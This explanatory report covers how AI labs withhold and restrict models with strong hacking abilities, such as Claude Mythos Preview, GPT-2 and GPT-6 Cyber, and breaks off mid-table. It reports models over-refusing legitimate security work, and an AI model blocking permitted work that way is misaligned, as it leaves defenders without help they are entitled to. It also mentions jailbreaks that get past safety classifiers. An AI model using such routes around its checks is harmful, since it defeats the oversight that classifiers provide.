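# What happens after an AI lab decides a model is too dangerous to release

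## What it means to withhold a model

A withheld model is a finished AI model that its developer keeps from the general public because of what the model can do. The developer may still use it and may give selected outsiders access. The practice became prominent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, presented Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, which would have meant releasing it to any paying or registered customer without individual vetting. Only about fifty organisations outside the company could use it.

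The reason was computer security. All software contains mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, which someone can use to break the software's security. To take advantage of a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that uses the flaw, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists and everyone who runs the software is at risk.

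### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the decision, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote up what it found. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then judged whether each report was real and worth pursuing.

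One of the flaws, 27 years old, was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The code that tracks which pieces of network traffic have arrived contained two small mistakes. Neither did harm alone, but together they let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to read and write video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake. Developers have since fixed both flaws. The FFmpeg flaw also shows the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit, since Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

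Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and woke up to a complete one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later called this jump one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout. Their greatest concern was that the model could combine small footholds into a complete attack. Nobody had trained it specifically to do so. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, so any developer pursuing the same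 progress should expect it too.

The case against release was mostly about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect tools of this kind to favour defenders eventually, as happened with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. In April, however, the makers of the affected software had fixed fewer than one percent of the flaws the model had found. Human reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic passed them on, to avoid overwhelming the software's maintainers, who then needed time to write fixes. A public release would have let any customer search for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still unfixed.

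Outsiders could check only part of this at the time, because Anthropic could not publish details of flaws that still had no fix. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of its reports that will let anyone confirm later that the reports existed in April. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the OpenBSD fix himself and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The same tests found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, a limit that Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities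 and limits* reported prominently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Evidence from outside the company therefore supports the claim Anthropic relied on most, but not the more alarming picture of a model that breaks into any well-defended network by itself.

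Anthropic's stated goal was to eventually let customers use models this strong safely and at scale, but it did not yet have safeguards good enough to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. A central safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. If a determined attacker can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, the classifier mainly stops people who were not much of a threat to begin with. Anthropic therefore planned to test and improve new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

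A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, says the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under that framework, Anthropic had judged the overall catastrophic risk to be low. It withheld the model at its own discretion, with no written threshold for imposing or lifting the restriction.

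### Degrees of withholding

When a lab decides a model is too dangerous to release, some people usually still use it. There are several levels of access between no use at all and general release, and Anthropic has by now applied most of them to its models.

In the strictest form of withholding, only the developer's own staff use the model. Mythos Preview began this way on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic gave its employees an early version after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Some versions are never released outside the company, such as the "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, which has no safeguards and which Anthropic uses to test how much harm the model could do.

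A developer can then give access to partners it has chosen individually, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined as launch partners. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, under terms that limited them to security work. Several partners had already been using the model for weeks when Anthropic announced on 7 April that it was withholding it.

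A developer can hand-pick only a limited number of users, and the alternative is to let people apply. This is usually called trusted access, and it gives users the developer has vetted access to a restricted model or to one with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program along these lines. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers, and those who qualify get the company's strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less.

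Under the mildest form of withholding, anyone may use the model and the developer holds back only some of its answers. Claude Fable 5 is an example, since it relies on safeguards instead of vetting each user. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called it the best publicly available model when it came out. Whether such a model still counts as withheld is partly a matter of judgment, and a security researcher whose requests the classifier keeps blocking will see it differently from a novelist who can use it freely.

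Models can move along this range quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but gave it only to a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) described them as "trusted cyber defenders" in a limited-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Google intended to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

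In all these arrangements, outside users send requests to a model running on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. They do not receive the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can therefore restrict or end their access later by closing an account, tightening a classifier or switching the model off. Anyone who has copied the weights, however, can run the model indefinitely without a classifier. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

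### GPT-2, the precedent of 2019

Seven years before Mythos Preview, another lab went through the whole sequence, from refusing to release a model to releasing it in full. That model looks harmless by present standards, but the episode was short and is unusually well documented.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a given opening with paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the lab would withhold the trained model because it was concerned that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce faked or abusive social media posts, and generate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work,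 but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field some time for discussion.

In May, OpenAI replaced its refusal to release GPT-2 with a plan to release it in four sizes, smallest first, and watch what people did with each before publishing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives the release dates and each model's size in parameters, meaning the number of weights.

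| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a blog post and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | sample texts from all four sizes, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | a first report on the staged release |
| November | 1.5 billion | an updated report and a detector for GPT-2 text |

Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under contract. The standard agreement barred commercial use, asked for a progress update every four weeks, and required partners to submit any manuscript to OpenAI for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. Researchers at one partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further on their own texts to generate new propaganda. But in a study at Cornell, another partner, readers rated the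 credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took that small difference as a reason to go ahead with the last stage of the release.

By then others had replicated GPT-2, and in August OpenAI counted more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Two master's students at Brown University put the weights of theirs online in late August. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that the pair had no previous experience with language models, adapted another lab's code, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train the full-sized model. They argued that plenty of people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

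OpenAI released its own full version on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it finished its staged release anyway to give the field one complete test case. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored forums where people discussed abusing the model and found little technical understanding and no sign of working tools. They acknowledged that this method would miss well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers, which do not plan in public. They also concluded that staged release mostly holds back attackers of low and middling skill, since highly skilled attackers can build their own models.

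Within days of the first announcement, many people said the danger was exaggerated. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that secrecy hurts students and academics with few resources and does little to stop malicious people. In a blog post that Zeus News reproduced, the researcher Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good, ordinary work that any of dozens of labs might have produced within a month or two, and wondered what withholding it could achieve. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. OpenAI also had defenders. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version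 yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release a useful experiment, while Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought it did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

The absence of misuse does not by itself show that withholding the model was necessary or unnecessary, because a successful precaution and a needless one have the same result. However, the Brown replication, a full-size model, was free for anyone to download for more than two months before OpenAI's last release stage, and OpenAI still found no serious misuse in November. This suggests that the final months of withholding prevented very little. It is weaker evidence about the first months, when no public copy existed and nobody knew what people would try.

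Mythos Preview met the same suspicion. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's early playbook and said the caution might be justified but "has elements of a publicity stunt". Willison agreed that such an announcement is a great way to build buzz, but still thought the caution warranted. A company may benefit from a warning that is correct, so a better test is how specific the warning is. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* (2026) that OpenAI acted in 2019 on a general precaution because it did not know what it had, whereas Anthropic could point to attackers getting zero-days for nearly all the software in use. Anthropic could also warn people who were able to fix the problem. EFF had pointed out that no vendor could fix the problem of believable fake news, so waiting did not help, but the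 OpenBSD developers were able to repair their code before Anthropic's announcement.

### What the decision leaves open

A developer that withholds a model still has to choose who may use it. OpenAI negotiated with each GPT-2 partner separately and found the process slow. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting partners once and then giving them several models under the same terms. They also worried about fairness, because researchers without large computing budgets have no way around the restriction.

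Every additional partner makes a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues describe this trade-off, considering hacks as well as careless insiders. It is more severe for a model like Mythos Preview, whose most useful partners are organisations with thousands of employees.

The value of withholding a model depends almost entirely on whether, and how soon, other labs will publish something similar. OpenAI did not know this before it announced GPT-2. Afterwards it tried to find out how replication efforts were going and mostly failed, because labs keep unfinished work private. Anthropic was also guessing when it wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread.

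At some point the developer has to revisit the decision. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months, and it did so. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what it and its partners had learned, but it made wider release of such models depend on progress on safeguards and gave no date for it. Anthropic would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

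## Who gets access to a withheld model, and on what terms

In April 2026, only organisations picked by Anthropic could use Claude Mythos Preview. By December, a freelance security researcher with a passport and a paid Claude subscription could apply for a newer Mythos model and might get an answer in two days. OpenAI and Google run similar programmes for their own restricted models. All three companies have to judge the person as well as the request, because a request to break into a computer reads much the same whether it comes from the owner's security team or from a thief.

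### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving other organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic counted itself among the twelve launch partners. The other eleven were Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and three firms that sell security products: Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Anthropic chose partners for the software they maintain, so it included Google, which trains competing models but also makes the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. More than 40 further organisations could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse.

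Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover most of the work during the trial period. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text, typically a little shorter than a word. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In return, it asked partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

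On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it selected partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, such an attack might affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, and many of the new members supply code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic did not publish their names, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

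Two hundred organisations is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic, in the same announcement, said would probably need the most advanced tools. It could not vet that many by hand, so in August it tried offering the model's results without direct access to the model. Companies on its Enterprise plan could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code. The customer selects a body of code and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve each fix. The product gives customers no way to ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest danger because it lets a malicious user steer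 the model, and that a tool that returns only patches or alerts carries much less risk.

That seems right, but a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning their own code. Anthropic says this is what the product is for.

### An application, step by step

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams a less restricted version of its Opus and Sonnet models. These teams need special access because the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models are conservative and block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In September, a safety classifier labelled the system administrator Sebastian van de Meer's work "cyber" during a session, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped answering, and an older model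 took over. He applied for verification the same day. His *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so the user may never see what set them off.

Applicants now choose one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail. Two of the levels include penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

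| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | penetration testing, building exploits and other attack tools | organisations only | up to 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
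| Specialized Access | testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | organisations only | up to 25 | none |

All three tiers include the Mythos models but differ in how much the classifiers let through. An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one can use the lower one while it waits. Running a power station does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators.

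**Proving identity.** An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Approval covers only one account, so a company with several has to apply for each.

**Proving purpose.** Applicants for Defense Access only have to describe their security work. Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that Anthropic can check. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's in-house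 team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must list what they cannot do under Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

These checks establish that an applicant is a real security professional, but Anthropic usually has only the customer's word that the target's owner agreed to a particular test.

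**Securing the account.** A thief who takes over an approved account gets everything the developer has unlocked for it. Defense users must therefore use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They must also replace their API keys, which programs use as passwords to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red teams must also work from company accounts on devices the organisation controls, restrict what those devices can connect to, and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. For most of these controls, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that they are in place.

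Approval can be narrow, as in Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email dated 2 September from the earlier, single-level programme. Anthropic lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing and similar work, but only for the uses the customer had described. It continued to block developing ransomware, stealing data in bulk, and building the servers criminals use to control hacked machines. The current tiers have their own list of uses forbidden to everyone, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Approved users still run into mistaken blocks, which they can report. Approval for security work doesn't lift blocks in other areas, so the safeguards on biology stay in place at every tier.

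**Logging and monitoring.** Anthropic keeps Mythos users' conversations for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, and people review the flags. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join the programme there because Bedrock does not yet support human review. Security teams may be reluctant to let a supplier keep notes on their unfixed flaws for 30 days. Customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it, and Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor records stored in the customer's own cloud.

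The price of access has fallen by about two-thirds. A large search in which a model reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $3,750 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, which brings the same search down to $1,200.

Approval to use Mythos covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate permission for each service, and the clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for services of this kind. It has since begun to also accept them for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let users write their own prompts are still ineligible.

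**Losing access.** Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose the special access until the number comes down. Access may also end for reasons unrelated to the user, as when US export controls made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable in the summer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

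Biologists have a similar scheme. The public Claude Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the knowledge that helps to design a medicine can also help to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry therefore had to use the weaker Opus models while the company and the US government set up an access programme for the Mythos class. Anthropic has since enrolled the first participants, and scientists can now apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic has published far less about the conditions of this scheme than about those for security work. Biology is a harder case in one respect, because most of what a misused model might reveal can't be fixed the way a software company can repair a flaw once somebody finds it.

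### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, verified people and organisations and relaxed their restrictions on a model that was also available to everyone else. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer blocks on defensive work. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

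OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests about a published flaw in widely used web software. The first asks for a working demonstration of the attack. Default GPT-5.5 declines and offers to check whether a system runs an affected version. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The second request is to run the attack against a live machine on the internet. This time the version for verified defenders also declines and suggests a safe way for users to check their own systems, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tests it successfully on the practice server. The wording of the request doesn't reveal who owns the live machine, so OpenAI has to settle that beforehand, when it decides who gets access.

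In August OpenAI renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue now offers general-purpose models without the outer layer of safeguards that screens requests, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. The company published a measurement of what each level unlocks, counting how often each model complied with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

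| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Surprisingly, removing the external filter made almost no difference to the requests in the second row, because the model itself had learned to refuse them. A developer who wants to serve professionals hired to attack systems therefore needs to train a separate model, because switching off a classifier isn't enough. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the change was a response to researchers who kept running into refusals with the older model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Blue is still the useful level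 for most defenders, because it removes false alarms in ordinary work such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

Both levels were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI verified their identity, had them sign legal statements about their work, monitored their use, and from 1 September required individuals to log in with a hardware security key. It also urged customers to run the models in isolated environments and to have a second automated check on risky actions, because a model with fewer safeguards can do damage if it misunderstands its instructions or if a criminal uses it.

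OpenAI's most recent model, GPT-6 Cyber, is harder to get. OpenAI released it on 5 November and rated its abilities "Critical", the top level in the company's risk framework, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported. Its predecessor was rated "High". OpenAI's researchers had used the new model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. At launch, only a small group of Daybreak Red customers got access, and the rest were to get it in the following weeks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Meanwhile, OpenAI let more organisations and individual researchers test its general model, GPT-6 Astra, through Blue. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives the price of GPT-6 Cyber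 as $20 and $100 per million tokens, so the large search described above would cost $3,000.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, lists three groups that get priority: governments and their cybersecurity agencies; operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance; and technology platforms that many others build on.

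Google could begin with so many partly because its first model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, is smaller and cheaper. It works inside CodeMender, a tool that looks for flaws, then writes and tests the repairs. Google argued that the largest models cost too much to run over a big company's entire code. It has since added a large model, Gemini 4 Argon. The public version has safeguards against misuse in hacking, but vetted Fairwind members can now use Argon without them, as Shao reported.

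Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and individuals cannot get access. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. The organisation may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing staff, must keep track of who uses the model, and may not share or resell access.

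| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber | Fairwind Program |
| Applicants | organisations; individuals at the lowest tier | organisations and individuals | organisations |
| Strongest model | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected Red customers first | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |
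| Checks | identity, evidence of security work; joint review with the US government at the top tier | identity, legal statements about authorised use | background check on security history and ethics |
| Login security | multi-factor authentication, phishing-resistant for all from 15 December | hardware keys for individuals; single sign-on and multi-factor authentication for Red organisations | phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication |
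| Oversight | 30 days of records by default, human review of flagged use | monitoring by OpenAI | partner must track employees' use |
| Work for clients | separate approval for each service | through approved security firms, which keep control of the model | no sharing or resale of access |

### A few institutions or many individuals

Glasswing was initially based on the argument that a few dozen well-chosen partners can protect a large share of the world's computers, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. With so few partners, the developer can also get to know each one, call someone when a log looks odd, and use an institution's concern for its reputation to hold it to its promises.

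The argument is weaker for software that no big institution looks after. Thousands of small projects are built into larger products, and hospitals and town councils run their own configurations that no supplier will ever test. Consultants or volunteers often have to examine these projects and configurations. OpenAI built its programme around this view, and says it wants to give trusted defenders everywhere these tools before attackers have them at scale.

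That approach becomes riskier as more users are approved. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved user in a thousand turns out to be a criminal or loses the account to one. A monitoring team might catch the two bad accounts among 2,000 users, but there would be 200 among 200,000 users, and one might be enough to do serious harm. Identity checks help mostly by deterrence, since users who have shown a passport know the police can trace them. They are less effective against someone using a stolen account, or against a state that can give its hackers genuine documents.

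The companies' access policies have become more alike. Anthropic started with a few institutions and now verifies individuals, while OpenAI started with broad verification and added a smaller group within it once GPT-6 Cyber reached the Critical rating. Both now let many people do defensive work and reserve the most dangerous abilities for a few organisations. This seems sensible if a company can tell the two kinds of work apart, but they overlap. Confirming that a flaw is real often means writing an exploit for it, and a defender who isn't allowed to write one can end up sending maintainers reports of flaws that aren't real.

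In OpenAI's partner programme, companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare use the restricted models on behalf of their customers. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) specifies that access stays with the partner. A water utility with no security staff can then benefit from the model without anyone having to vet the utility, provided it can afford to hire a partner.

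### Who gets left out

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Axios argued that a security company's advantage, which for decades had come from its talent, data and infrastructure, now also depended on whether an AI company gave it access to its models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Those without it could use Fable 5, but Anthropic had set that model's safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would send some legitimate security questions to a weaker model. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

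The commercial motive is real. Shao describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses, and the company had just hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expected the world to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as the year before. This doesn't mean the restrictions are a pretext, since a company interested only in revenue would have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. But one company now sells security products, decides which rival products may use its best model, and wrote the rules for deciding, which should make even a well-meaning firm somewhat uneasy.

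Small open-source maintainers have a different complaint, which the developer and teacher Andrew O'Shei made the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) wrote that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, but the open-source projects those companies depend on have no such budgets. Their maintainers end up having other people's automated discovery tools run on their code. O'Shei welcomed the head start but objected to who gets it.

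The companies have mostly replied with free services:

- Anthropic created a fund in August with $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. In October, when it launched what it calls its Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) offered such projects regular free scans by its strongest models, and sent engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.
- OpenAI gives selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its security tool. In June it also started Patch the Planet, which TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes as a joint effort with security firms, researchers and the maintainers themselves.
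- Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give hands-on security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities.

This is substantial help, and the October reform matters more than any of the donations because maintainers can now apply for Defense Access themselves, without a corporate sponsor. But maintainers lack time more than anything else. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but checking, reporting and fixing them. Credits and scans produce more reports, and they reduce a volunteer's workload only if somebody also writes the patch, so the parts of these schemes that pay for fixes deserve more praise than the parts that pay for searching.

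Independent researchers have got only part of the access they wanted from Anthropic. Its Defense tier admits them, including bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software makers. But Red Team Access, which covers developing exploits, is only for organisations, so an individual without a registered business cannot get it, however strong their supporting evidence. OpenAI's August rules were less restrictive and allowed approved individuals into Red as well.

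The least settled question is which countries get access. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reproduced a partial list of the countries in the June expansion, which the Financial Times had obtained. Apart from India, every country on it is rich: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight other European countries, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic says that most of the new members provide infrastructure to many more countries than they are based in, and that it intends to reach much further. A bank in Nairobi benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it gets no help with the software it wrote itself.

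Some of the obstacles are in the rules themselves. In October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic also promised more caution towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries are reasonable, because a government that can order a company to share a login has in effect obtained the model. But the rules also mean that an honest hospital can be rejected because of the country it is in. For the top tier, foreign applicants also need a review involving the US government, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) confirms that this review covers every member. Anthropic says it is working with Washington to make more organisations eligible,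 at home and abroad.

Each company still decides for itself who gets access, but one remedy would be to give that decision to an independent body. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that such a body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. The body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and vet each applicant once for all three companies, so that small firms would not have to go through vetting three times.

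## What the rules for disclosing software flaws teach about withholding models

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an independent body at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has collected reports of software vulnerabilities, passed them on to the software's makers and decided when to tell the public. AI companies that withhold models have borrowed the basic idea of telling a few people about the danger first, so that they can repair what they can before everyone else finds out. Software disclosure has had decades of trial and error, and some of its lessons apply to models better than others.

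### Fixed deadlines

In the 1990s, security researchers disagreed about what to do after finding a software flaw. Supporters of full disclosure published everything immediately. They argued that software makers tended to ignore private reports, and that criminals might already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy only kept users from protecting themselves. Critics answered that most criminals did not know about a flaw until somebody published it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately, then publishes after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

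In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC 2000). Supporters of full disclosure thought this was far too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected in *Government Technology* that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also thought CERT/CC would be "damned" whatever it did. The rule still stands, but CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair means changing an established technical standard. CERT/CC negotiates dates with software makers, but its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that anyone who reports a flaw accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over its own publications.

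Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, has the best-known disclosure deadline. It has changed its rule repeatedly.

| From | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
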